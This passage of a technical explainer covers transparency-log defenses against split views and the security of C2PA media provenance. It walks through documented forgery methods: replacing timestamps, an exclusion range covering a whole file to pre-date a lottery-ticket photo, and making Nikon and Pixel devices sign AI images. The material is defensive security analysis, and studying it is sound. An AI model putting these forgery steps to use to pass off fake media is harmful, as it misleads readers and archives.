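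The quorum rule alone wouldn't prevent a fork. With 17 monitors and f = 8, a signature needs nine shares. A dishonest log could get eight corrupt monitors and one honest monitor to sign one root, and the same eight with a different honest monitor to sign another. The waiting in step 2 prevents this as long as messages between honest monitors arrive within a known time. An attacker who could delay those messages longer could create a fork.

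Kong and colleagues tested CTng with 32 monitors on virtual machines, at 400,000 certificates an hour, slightly more than the global rate in December 2024. With f = 8, the last honest monitor finished in 67 seconds. When the logs split their data into coded pieces and each monitor had to receive only some of them directly, the time fell to 35 seconds. In a separate test with f = 3, tripling the number of certificates raised the time from 33 to 77 seconds.

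These times are short enough for ten-minute periods, which the tests used. A website might then wait slightly over 20 minutes before every browser accepts its new certificate. With daily periods, a browser would download about 249 KB a day, which also covers every revoked certificate.

The tests used artificial certificates and a simple simulated network, and Kong and colleagues leave trials across real distances to future work. This gap is significant because safety depends on how long messages can take. A network of 32 monitors could avoid that dependence by requiring 21 shares for a joint signature instead of nine. The quorum rule would then hold, since 21 + 21 is more than 32 + 8, and the 24 honest monitors could still supply the 21 shares. Slow messages could delay a signature but couldn't produce a fork.

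### Publishing the root on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger maintained by many computers under rules that make them agree on one history. An operator can publish its root there, as it might in a newspaper. The bank and the manager then both check their checkpoints against the published root.

The operator might publish two roots, so readers need a rule about which one counts. One solution is for each publishing transaction to spend a coin that the previous one created. The blockchain doesn't let anyone spend the same coin twice, so the transactions form a single sequence. Readers also have to see the real blockchain. If the bank learns the root from a server that the vendor controls, the vendor can still show it a different root from the one other readers see.

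One root covers any number of entries, so an operator that publishes hourly pays 24 fees a day. But a transaction takes time to become hard to reverse, by convention about an hour on Bitcoin. The bank has to delay each payment until then or accept entries that no published root covers yet. Kong and colleagues also object that some blockchain designs for certificates would require replacing the whole existing system, but this applies less to a log that uses the blockchain only to publish its root.

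| Remedy | Who must be honest | Main cost | How long a fork can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | A chain of readers that links both sides of the fork | Getting the right readers to compare | Until they compare |
| Anonymous checks | Whoever runs the anonymous channel | Extra requests | Until one of the checks exposes it |
| Witnesses | Enough witnesses that k + m > n + f | Under a second per checkpoint | Until monitors next see m signatures |
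| Joint signatures (CTng) | All but f of at least 2f + 1 monitors, with messages arriving on time | A wait for each new certificate | Browsers never accept it |
| Blockchain | Those who control most of the chain's computing power or stake | A fee per root and a wait for confirmation | Until the next root is confirmed |

Witnesses are the best remedy for the bank because they are the only one in the table that can stop the forked payment without delaying genuine ones for minutes or hours.

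### Who runs witnesses today

The Witness Network, a public effort, keeps a directory of witnesses and open lists of logs that the witnesses load automatically. A log operator who wants countersignatures asks to join a list. Capacity doesn't seem to be a problem. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, reports in *Certificate Transparency* that it has tested one of its witnesses with 50,000 logs.

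Witness reliability is less advanced. IPng runs a testing witness and a staging witness (a trial version close to the final one), but its production witness has no launch date. TrustFabric is also still preparing its production witness. IPng's witnesses already publish a post-quantum key alongside an elliptic-curve one, which matters because anyone who could compute the witnesses' private keys could countersign a fork.

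Sigsum, an open-source project for logging signatures, has got further. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first built-in policy for production use, which has two logs and three witnesses. The encryption program age already uses this policy for its releases.

### Auditors for messaging apps

Split views also matter for encrypted messaging services, which give each user's app other people's public keys. Valsorda notes that Apple, WhatsApp and Signal have deployed key transparency, which logs these keys much as the keyserver does. A service trying to read Alice's messages to Bob by giving her a false key for him would then have to show the two of them different logs.

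McMillion's draft lets a service hire an outside auditor, who checks that the log only grows and signs its root. Alice's app requires a recent signature from the auditor. Auditors normally work in the background to avoid slowing the service down, and each service limits how far behind they may fall. A fork can go undetected for as long as that limit allows, or indefinitely if the auditor colludes. A service without an outside party must have its apps check for forks regularly, through anonymous requests or comparisons between users.

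Several third parties can sign jointly to make collusion harder, and McMillion requires at least a majority of them to sign. A bare majority is a weak minimum under the quorum rule. With two signatures out of three, k + m is 4, which is more than 3 + f only if f is zero, so a single corrupt auditor could help the service maintain a fork. Requiring three signatures out of four would tolerate one corrupt auditor.

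The standards are still drafts. Linker published a new version of the technical specification, *Key Transparency Protocol* (2026), on 2 November. At least two auditing programs exist: Signal's and one that Cloudflare had written to complement it, according to the minutes of a July 2025 meeting (*keytrans*, 2025).

### Separate signatures from the same party

All these thresholds assume that different signatures come from different parties. In July 2026, the open-source project Sigstore disclosed a flaw in its sigstore-go library, which failed to check this. Sigstore helps developers sign programs and record the signatures in public logs, and other software uses the library to verify them. Users could configure the library to accept a program only with proof from two or more logs, so that one compromised log wouldn't be enough.

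According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), the library counted log entries instead of separate logs, so an attacker who controlled one log could forge two entries at different positions and have them counted as two logs. The library made the same mistake with certificate logs, where it could count one log several times if a certificate contained several promises from that log. As a result, requiring five logs gave users no more protection than requiring one.

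Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* reports the project's advice that users who couldn't upgrade had no workaround "beyond relying on trusted logs", which these users had been trying to avoid. Cosign, Sigstore's own signing tool, was unaffected only because it never required more than one log.

Counting each key once would have prevented this attack, but one party can hold many keys. Transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 small witness devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, and that TrustFabric is the one "reputational unit" behind them. A reader who requires ten of those 15 signatures still depends mostly on TrustFabric. Valsorda's policy format can group witnesses, so that a policy requires signatures from three operators and lets each operator use any of its machines.

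But someone has to know which witnesses are under common control. The three witnesses in Sigsum's production policy have different keys and belong to three companies, Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, but Rudberg acknowledges that all three have the same parent company.

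## Signed histories for photographs, video and AI output

A news photograph can pass through a camera, an editing program, an agency and several websites, and no single log covers all those steps. The C2PA standard therefore puts the record inside the file, in a signed block of data called a manifest. A reader can check the manifest without contacting a log operator, but has no public list to search for manifests that shouldn't exist.

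### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flood with a camera that supports C2PA. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the standard, the camera builds the manifest roughly like this:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the picture. One has to state whether the device created the picture or opened an existing one. Others might give the camera's make or contain a thumbnail.
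2. It hashes the file, skipping the space where the manifest will go, and records the hash in another assertion.
3. It writes a claim, which lists every assertion with its hash.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and adds its certificate.
5. If it has a connection, it gets a timestamp for the signature from a timestamp authority and stores it next to the signature.

A validator, the program that checks a manifest, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, verifies the signature, and hashes the file again. It also checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. C2PA calls a manifest well-formed if software can read it, valid if its signature and hashes also pass, and trusted if the certificate also leads back to an accepted authority.

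Since version 2.0, in January 2024, C2PA has intended its trust list for certificates that identify devices and programs, not people or organisations. A trusted manifest on the flood picture therefore shows that a camera's key signed it, but may not name the photographer. The claim also separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those it only passes on, such as a caption the photographer typed. A reader who misses this distinction may think that the signer vouches for the caption.

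### Edited pictures, video and AI output

The newspaper now crops the picture. Its editing program checks the camera's manifest, records the result and copies the manifest into the new file. It then adds a second manifest, which cites the original picture as the parent of the new one, lists the crop and contains a hash of the cropped version. C2PA calls such sources ingredients, and a picture assembled from several others can cite each of them. A reader can trace the published picture back to the camera and verify a signature at each step.

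The reader can't repeat the check of the camera's hash, though, because it covers the uncropped file, which the reader doesn't have. Validators therefore skip that check for ingredients, and the reader has to rely on the editing program's record that the original matched the hash. An intruder who controls the program could attach the genuine camera manifest to an unrelated picture and describe the change as a crop. If the camera's manifest contains a thumbnail, the reader can at least compare the two pictures by eye.

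The newspaper may also remove an assertion, such as one giving the location, to protect a source. The new claim must declare the removal, and C2PA doesn't let anyone remove the list of actions or the file's hash.

The signer can divide a video into blocks and build a Merkle tree over them, so that a player can check each block and its position before showing it. With a single hash for the whole video, viewers would have to download all of it before checking any of it. Version 2.3 added support for live broadcasts, whose segments have sequence numbers, and for plain text, where invisible characters hold the manifest.

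An AI image generator can make a manifest much as a camera does. The manifest lists "created" as the first action and gives the source type as trainedAlgorithmicMedia, a standard code for content made by a trained model. It can also cite the user's prompt or a starting image as inputs. If somebody generates a picture of a flood and leaves the manifest in place, a validator can report that AI made the picture and name the software that signed it. But a generator might not add a manifest, and a user can delete one, so a missing label doesn't show that a picture came from a camera.

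### What C2PA promises

According to its security document, C2PA aims to ensure that validators detect any change to a manifest and any attempt to attach it to a different file. It doesn't guarantee confidentiality, and its threat model excludes attacks by quantum computers. C2PA also acknowledges that an attacker could feed false data into a camera between the lens and the processor, and the camera would sign it.

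The table shows what the design should achieve if validators check everything.

| Attacker | What a manifest does against it |
|---|---|
| Editor | Exposes changes to the assertions, the claim and the hashed parts of the file, but doesn't prevent removal of the manifest |
| Intruder | Nothing, if it can make the camera or editing program sign false content |
| Dishonest operator | Needs no log. A website that stores or checks manifests can hide one or misreport the result, but can't alter one without breaking the signature |
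| Rogue signer | Nothing, until someone revokes the certificate and validators check for this |
| Colluding parties | Nothing, if a signer and a timestamp authority collude to give a false picture a false date |

### Five goals and how they failed

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, published in April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested how far the design meets its goals in practice. They examined version 2.2 of the standard, several validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. They also modelled C2PA's core protocols, and their use with the standard timestamp protocol, in CPSA, a program that searches for the different ways a protocol can run when an attacker controls the messages. In their summary, they extend their criticisms to versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the standard.

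Two of the five goals they examined are C2PA's own. They argue that any system of this kind also needs the other three.

| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect changes to the manifest's claims | Yes | Validators may accept a stolen key after its certificate has been revoked |
| Validators detect changes to the hashed part of the file | Yes | The same |
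| The camera and the validator agree on the timestamp | No | Anyone can replace the timestamp |
| Validators agree with each other | No | The rules leave important checks optional |
| Validators detect changes to any part of the file | No | The hash can leave out parts of the file |

Someone without a private key still can't change the hashed part of a picture undetected. C2PA's two goals may fail mainly when an attacker has a key, which its threat model assumes attackers don't have. That assumption is a weak defence, because keys do get stolen, which is why certificate authorities revoke certificates.

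Krawetz is a long-standing critic of C2PA and has been evaluating it since 2021, according to UMBC (2026), the university where most of the other researchers work. His stance has little bearing on the findings below, because most of them come from altered files and public validators, and others can repeat the tests.

### Replacing a timestamp

The camera signs the claim before getting a timestamp for the signature, so the signature doesn't cover the timestamp. Someone without any signing keys can therefore delete the timestamp and get a new one for the same signature. Golaszewski and colleagues altered an image's timestamp this way, and validators displayed the date with no indication that it might not be the original.

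An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the attack can make a picture look newer but not older. Suppose the camera signed the flood picture in March, and someone wants to pass it off as a picture of a flood in September. A new timestamp from September would be valid and accurate, since it shows only that the signature existed by then, but it would mislead readers who take it for the date of the photograph.

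An editor can also make an old, genuine photograph fail the check by deleting its timestamp without replacing it, because a manifest with no timestamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting timestamped evidence in an assertion covered by the claim's signature, so that replacing the evidence would invalidate the signature. The standard already lets the camera include a claimed signing time under the signature. In the flood example, a reader who saw a claimed time in March beside a timestamp from September would have reason to be suspicious. But the claimed time is optional and only as reliable as the camera's clock.

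### Leaving parts of a file out of the hash

C2PA manifests can specify exclusion ranges, which are parts of the file that the hash skips. The toy hash chain used earlier for payments (multiply by 7, add the next value, keep the last three digits) shows the effect. Suppose a file has a header (12), a location (51), a picture (340) and a manifest. An attacker changes the location to 80 in one copy and the picture to 610 in another.

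| Parts left out of the hash | Signed hash | Hash with the false location | Hash with the false picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | 285 | 488, detected | 555, detected |
| Manifest and location | 424 | 424, missed | 694, detected |
| Whole file | 0 | 0, missed | 0, missed |

The hash can't cover the whole file. The manifest contains the hash, so the hash has to leave out the manifest. The file format can require other exclusions. A PNG image, for example, consists of chunks, each with its own checksum. The checksum of the chunk that holds the manifest depends on the finished manifest, so the hash has to skip that checksum too.

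When the signer lists the parts to exclude from the hash, the hash covers any added content by default. C2PA found that if the signer listed the parts to include instead, attackers could add content outside those parts and change what viewers see.

The hash could cover a photograph's location. Leaving it out lets a newspaper delete the location later without breaking the hash, but also lets anyone change it. Golaszewski and colleagues did so with a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming validator displayed the false location. They suggest using additional signatures to allow such deletions instead.

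C2PA states that the signer isn't responsible for metadata outside the manifest, whether or not the hash covers it. That is clear enough to an engineer, but a reader who sees a location next to a valid signature will probably trust the location too.

### A timestamp on nothing

In October 2026 the security researcher Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, demonstrated what a dishonest signer could do with exclusions. He produced a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a genuine timestamp from before the draw:

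1. He photographed a real ticket a few hours before the EuroMillions draw of 28 August.
2. He made a manifest whose exclusion range covered all 3,995,383 bytes of the file. The hash in the manifest was therefore the hash of no data at all.
3. He signed the claim, having shown earlier that he could get false claims signed on phones like Google's Pixel, and obtained a timestamp.
4. After the draw, he edited the winning numbers into the picture.

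The signatures and the timestamp remained valid, and none of the verification tools he could find reported anything unusual. The timestamp authority had done its job, but the signature it stamped didn't depend on the picture. For comparison, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* shows an ordinary manifest that excludes 51,179 bytes.

A forger wouldn't need to start with a similar picture, because Buchanan's manifest should fit any picture in a file of exactly the same length, and the forger can pad a shorter file to that length. So a forger could get a timestamp in August and choose the picture in December. This defeats C2PA's aim of detecting a manifest attached to a different file, but it doesn't violate the weaker guarantee of detecting changes to the hashed part of a file, because that part is empty.

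Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard already seems to forbid Buchanan's file, so at least part of the fault he attributes to the standard seems to lie with the validators. The standard requires validators to reject a file if the exclusion range containing the manifest also contains anything other than the manifest and padding. For JPEG images like Buchanan's, validators must also compare the length of that range with the length of the manifest's segments. His range contained the whole picture, so a validator that applied either rule should have rejected the file.

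Enforcing these rules wouldn't be enough, because a dishonest signer could exclude the manifest from the hash in one byte range and the picture in another. Version 2.3 requires only an informational message about additional excluded ranges, and the reader may never see it. The standard has a stricter method that hashes a file by its named sections and allows additional excluded ranges to contain only metadata. But C2PA only recommends this method, so a dishonest signer can use byte ranges instead.

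Buchanan proposes that the standard specify, for each file format, exactly which parts a signer may exclude, and that validators reject all other exclusions. In a PNG image, the permitted part might be the manifest's chunk, with its length, type and checksum. Limiting the size of exclusions would be simpler but less safe, because changing a small part of some specially constructed files can alter the picture's whole appearance.

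### Validators that disagree

Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA validators can give different results for identical files. One widely used validator marked some images valid that another marked invalid, and validators also gave conflicting results on whether AI had made an image. The validators failed to meet a modest goal, which requires conforming validators to agree only when they use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists.

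Two validators can both follow the standard and reach opposite results. For example, the standard lets a validator skip the online check for whether a certificate has been revoked. A validator also needs to support only one version of the standard and may ignore parts of a manifest that it doesn't recognise.

Version 2.3 lets the signer state which version a manifest follows, but the statement is optional and validators can ignore it. An editing program can also record which version and trust list it used to check a source. These records help explain why validators disagree but don't prevent disagreements. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* defines a format for exporting validation results, which helps compare two validators' reports but doesn't show which is right.

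### Photographs that outlive their certificates

C2PA's security document states that validators can check manifests indefinitely, even after the signer's certificate expires. But the standard allows this only with a valid timestamp from before the expiry date, and it recommends timestamps without requiring them. A camera with no internet connection may not be able to get one when it takes a picture.

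Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Some signed media have become unverifiable within months, but US rules require election records to be kept for 22 months, certain financial records for 25 months, and political advertisements for two years.

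An archive can prevent this by adding a timestamp before the certificate expires. Since version 2.2, it has been able to do so in an update manifest, which adds to the record without changing the picture. An archive that receives a picture after the certificate expires is too late, because a new timestamp would fall outside the validity period.

Timestamps bring a different long-term risk. C2PA accepts them even after the timestamp authority's certificate has expired, and doesn't require validators to check whether that certificate has been revoked. This keeps old photographs valid, but someone with an old camera key and an old authority key could later forge a backdated photograph. To tell the real photographs from such forgeries, an archive would need to renew its timestamps, as with the payment approval.

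### Certification without inspection

The conformance programme could have caught validators that ignore the rules. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, says the programme ensures that products behave consistently. The group's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* contrasts "claims of utility" with "verifiable behavior".

Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products. The programme doesn't examine source code or test how a product works, and it sets no security requirements for validators. The disagreements between certified validators are strong evidence against the Initiative's description. A better programme could give each validator a set of hostile files, including one like Buchanan's, and refuse to certify any validator that accepted them. These tests would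 be easy to run, though they would miss some flaws that an independent code review might find.

### What a revised standard can fix

C2PA doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the study or to Buchanan, so its response has to be judged mainly from later versions of its specification. C2PA lists stronger validation and tamper detection among the improvements in version 2.3. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 also added exclusion ranges to the method that hashes files by named sections, making it more flexible but giving validators more to check.

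The faults in the study all have plausible remedies, though they need action from different people.

| Fault | Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable timestamps | Put evidence of the time under the claim's signature | C2PA and makers of cameras and software |
| Unprotected parts of files | Permit only specified exclusions for each format, and reject others | C2PA and makers of validators |
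| Contradictory results | Make the important checks mandatory | C2PA and makers of validators |
| Expired credentials | Require a timestamp before the certificate expires | C2PA, signers and archives |
| Certification without inspection | Test products and have independent experts review them | C2PA's conformance programme |

Most of these remedies have drawbacks. Stricter exclusions make it harder to remove private information later, and a mandatory timestamp is a problem for a photographer without an internet connection. Old cameras and validators may also remain in use for years after the standard changes.

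Even a perfect revision couldn't guarantee that signed statements are true. A caption could still give the wrong town, and a rogue signer could still label an AI image as a photograph. Checking the caption requires evidence from outside the file, such as other pictures of the same street or a call to someone who lives there. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest linking C2PA to fact-checking services, information about a source's reputation, and the original publication. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

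## Compromised cameras and signing keys

When a rogue signer puts a real camera's signature on an AI-generated picture, the file contains no error for even a strict validator to find. Any evidence against the picture has to come from outside the file.

A false picture can get a camera's genuine signature in three ways:

- A thief copies the private key and signs pictures on another machine.
- The key stays inside the camera or phone, but someone with control of the device makes it sign files that never came through the lens. This person may be the device's owner.
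- Nobody interferes with the key or the software, and the camera photographs a screen that shows a false picture.

Secure chips are fairly good at preventing key theft. In the two failures described below, at Nikon and Google, the keys never left the hardware.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a software update, presenting it as protection against falsified images. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it. The camera can combine a new exposure with a picture already on its memory card. Horshack used a picture from a second camera that had no signing certificate, and the Z6 III signed the combined image as its own without checking where that picture came from.

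Nikon suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). In the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

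The suspension kept new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner synchronised it with Nikon's cloud service, which a forger would avoid doing. In mid-September Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials too, but Nikon had little choice, because the flaw had existed since the launch and any of the signed pictures could have been a forgery.

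The revocation had little effect on readers because validators didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so the pug image still passed. It failed once Horshack turned the check on, and he asked the developers of one widely used validator to enable it by default. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged images.

Golaszewski and colleagues found the same problem more than six months after the revocation. Adobe Inspect still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another certified validator, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The researchers' paper dates the revocation to November 2025, but it appeared less than six months later, in April 2026, so PetaPixel's September date fits better.

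### The phone with the highest rating

Google's Pixel 10 has a much stronger design. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, report that its camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest rating C2PA's conformance programme then offered. Before Google certifies a signing key, the phone has to send an attestation showing that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, and that the request came from the real camera app. The attestation also shows how recent the phone's security updates are and that the key was created by a secure chip, which never releases it.

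In August 2026 Buchanan, the security researcher who later made the lottery-ticket photograph, defeated this kind of protection. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a valid signature from the Pixel camera app, and a video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera.

The attestation mainly records how the phone started. An owner who wants full control of an Android phone normally unlocks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The attestation records this, and Google refuses to certify the key. But an intruder can also get full control by exploiting a flaw in the running system. The attestation then accurately shows a locked bootloader, Google's software at startup, and the latest update installed, so Google's servers issue the certificate.

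The intruder still can't copy the key, but with full control of the operating system, the intruder can impersonate the camera app and have the chip sign any file. The chip receives only the data to sign, so it can't verify whether that data came from the camera's sensor.

Lynch and Hanna acknowledged in 2025 that the security of any claim depends on an intact app and operating system, and that both need the latest security updates. Those updates weren't enough, because when Buchanan published, publicly available software could take over fully updated Pixels. He had originally used a hardware attack, which updates mostly can't fix, though an update to a cheap Samsung phone did block one version of it.

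Buchanan says he tested the software attack on the Pixel 8a and 9a, so his article doesn't show that it worked on a Pixel 10. But the Pixel 10 also relies on its operating system to pass genuine pictures to the chip, so a similar software flaw would probably have the same effect.

One compromised phone could sign forged pictures for thousands of paying customers, even though few people would hack their own phone to fake a holiday picture. Buchanan also points out that undisclosed security flaws are stockpiled by governments and forensics companies, which are among the forgers readers most need protection from.

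Buchanan says Google had at least 90 days' notice. On the day he published, the camera label disappeared from his YouTube video, and he replaced the video with another forgery. He presumes someone removed the label by hand. Google doesn't seem to have published a fuller response or announced a change to the design. A week later, Google brought C2PA data to a larger audience by showing it for photographs, video and audio in Google Messages, according to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026).

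### What revocation can repair

A certificate authority revokes a certificate by announcing that validators should no longer trust it. Revocation sets a date after which signatures are invalid, but it doesn't identify which pictures are forgeries. The validator still needs to know whether each signature was made before or after that date.

Suppose a thief copies the key from a press photographer's camera on 10 March. The photographer discovers the theft on 10 June, and the authority revokes the certificate that day. The table shows which pictures a careful reader should accept, first if they know about the March theft and then if they know only about the June revocation.

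| Picture | Date in the manifest | Independent timestamp | Theft dated to March | Only the June date known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from February | February | February | Accept | Accept |
| Genuine, from February | February | None | Reject | Reject |
| Genuine, from April | April | April | Reject | Accept |
| Forged in April | April | April | Reject | Accept, wrongly |
| Forged in April | February | None | Reject | Reject |
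| Forged in July | February | July | Reject | Reject |

A timestamp keeps the genuine February picture credible because the thief didn't have the key in February. Without a timestamp, the reader can't tell the genuine picture from the thief's backdated one and has to reject both.

The pictures from April are harder to judge because the photographer's and the thief's have equally good signatures and timestamps, so no rule based on dates can separate them. The authority should choose the earliest plausible date for the theft, even though this means rejecting some genuine pictures. The photographer might still show that those are genuine with other evidence, such as a newspaper's record of receiving them.

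The timestamp should come from outside the camera. The Pixel 10 can timestamp its own pictures offline, using a protected clock that it synchronises when it is online. This is useful in remote places, but the reader must then trust the same phone for both the picture and the date. Buchanan has not tested this clock but is highly sceptical of it.

The example also assumes that the photographer was honest in February. A dishonest owner could have used the trick from the lottery-ticket forgery, so the February timestamp rules out the thief but not the owner.

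### Why C2PA made the check optional

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect readers' privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues explain that C2PA allows these checks only through the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which a validator requests the status of a specific certificate. If that certificate belongs to a single camera or photograph, the request can reveal what the reader is viewing, which someone looking at a picture of a banned protest has good reason to avoid.

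C2PA forbids the main alternative, a revocation list. With a list, the validator downloads the details of all revoked certificates and searches them on the reader's device. The authority learns that somebody downloaded the list but not which picture they wanted to check. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists are therefore much better for privacy. This is a strong objection, because privacy is also C2PA's reason for making checks optional.

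Revocation lists can be out of date. A validator that downloads one each morning could miss a certificate revoked at noon. The lists can also grow large if every photograph has its own certificate. Suppose an authority has to revoke the certificates of 10,000 phones that have each signed 3,000 photographs, and each list entry takes 20 bytes. The list would take up 200 KB with one certificate per phone, but 600 MB before compression with one per photograph.

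The Pixel 10 uses a new key and certificate for every photograph. Lynch and Hanna say this prevents anyone, including Google, from linking a person's photographs to each other. This protects someone who posts one picture under their own name and another anonymously. But it also seems to mean that if Google discovers a compromised phone, it can't identify the other pictures the phone signed. Google could revoke the certificate of a forgery that somebody reports, but the phone's other pictures would remain valid.

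### Signing inside the sensor

Apple introduced a different system, Apple Reference Image, in September 2026 for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) notes launch restrictions in China and the EU. Apple (2026) argues that signing a picture after the phone has processed it leaves too many chances to replace the picture first. In its system, the image sensor signs the data before the operating system receives it:

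1. The photographer turns on a special mode, and the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from changing the pixels.
2. The sensor signs the raw pixels immediately after capture.
3. The phone adds two timestamps from Apple's servers, one from before the capture and one from after it.
4. If the photographer wants a viewable version, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check it, apply the minimum processing and sign the result.

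Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. An intruder who takes over the operating system can't make the sensor sign an AI-generated file, because the sensor signs only what it captures. This removes the weakness that Buchanan exploited on the Pixel.

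The two timestamps also improve on C2PA's single one. Suppose the phone received a timestamp at 14:05, took a picture at 14:12 and received another timestamp at 14:13. The picture must date from those eight minutes, so nobody can pass off a picture of an old flood as new by getting a fresh timestamp. Phones renew the earlier timestamp every 15 minutes on average, but a phone that is offline for two days can only date a picture to within those two days.

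Apple can also revoke all pictures from one sensor if a series of them drifts too far from the physical characteristics expected of Apple's sensors. Gregory explains that Apple's servers use an AI model to score whether the raw data has those characteristics. Apple says it can revoke the pictures without exposing the photographer, and that outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Google's design seems to rule out this kind of revocation.

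The drawback is greater dependence on Apple. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objection that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple also signs all the finished pictures with the same key, so anyone who stole it could forge a picture from any phone.

| Attacker | What Apple's system should do against it |
|---|---|
| Editor | Exposes changes to the signed picture |
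| Intruder | Prevents the phone's operating system from substituting another picture |
| Dishonest operator | Lets outsiders audit the servers' software, but readers still rely on Apple to use its signing key properly |
| Rogue signer | Allows Apple to revoke one sensor's pictures, if it notices the forgeries |
| Colluding parties | Little, if they include someone who can misuse Apple's key |

Most of these claims come from Apple, and outside researchers have had less than three months to test the system. Gregory, who has built and evaluated such tools for more than a decade, calls it the most reliable approach yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. But Apple briefed him before the launch, and he based his judgement on the company's description.

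### Photographing a screen

In August, before Apple released its system, Buchanan predicted that the system might push forgers towards photographing screens. If somebody photographs an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor, the sensor records the light accurately and the timestamps are correct. Revoking the key would achieve nothing, because nobody has misused it. The signature is misleading only because readers take it to mean that the flood happened.

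A depth sensor can make this harder by measuring the distance to many points in the scene at once. In a real street, a car might be 3 metres away and the wall behind it 5 metres, but if the street is on a monitor, every point might be about half a metre away. The depth data must also carry the sensor's signature, or an intruder who controls the phone could invent it. Depth is little help with distant landscapes, which are beyond a phone's range, or with documents and posters, which are flat.

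Software can also look for signs of a screen in the picture. Gregory says that specialist camera apps have done this for a while, but that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis does. Such checks are never certain, and when few pictures show screens, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of photographed screens and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures. Among 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are photographs of screens, it would flag 95 of those and 999 others. Only about 9% of the flagged pictures would be photographs of screens, so a flag is better used to prompt a closer look than to revoke a credential automatically.

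### Choosing between the remedies

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, by Microsoft's Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), recommends stronger hardware and more honest labels. It concludes that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance and that capture devices need secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware. The Pixel had a secure chip, but such hardware isn't enough if it signs whatever the operating system sends.

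Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, certificates can also state how secure the signing device is, so validators could show weaker devices differently. This rating helps readers compare designs, but a compromised phone would have the same high rating as an uncompromised one of the same model. Young and colleagues say certificates must reflect the security a device truly offers, and by that criterion the Pixel forgeries are a reason to lower the Pixel's rating.

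The other remedies work against different kinds of forgery.

| Remedy | Stolen key | Device that signs any file | Photograph of a screen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each device | Limits the damage to one device | Allows the authority to revoke that device | No help | Readers can link the device's pictures |
| Short-lived certificates | Limit how long the thief can use the key | Help only if the authority refuses to renew them | No help | The device must go online regularly |
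| A public log of signatures | Lets the owner find unfamiliar signatures | Little help if the owner is the forger | No help | Can reveal when and how often somebody takes pictures |
| Signing in the sensor | Depends on how well the sensor guards its key | Blocks files from outside the sensor | No help | New hardware |
| Depth data | No help unless a separate key signs it | Helps if the sensor signs it | Exposes many nearby screens | More hardware, and some false alarms |

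Short-lived certificates would have helped Nikon. If each had lasted a week, the suspension on 5 September would have ended trusted signing by 12 September, even on cameras whose owners never synchronised them. Validators can check an expiry date without contacting anyone, so short lifetimes also avoid the privacy problem with revocation queries. Genuine pictures would still need timestamps to remain valid after their certificates expired. On the Pixel, short lifetimes would have helped less, because a compromised phone could pass attestation again and get a new certificate.

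A public log of signatures would work somewhat like Certificate Transparency. If the press photographer took 200 pictures in April and the log listed 201 under the camera's key, the photographer would learn of the theft in April instead of June. The log would also independently date each signature. But it conflicts with Google's approach to privacy, in which a phone uses a new key for every picture, because the owner couldn't tell which unfamiliar entries came from that phone.

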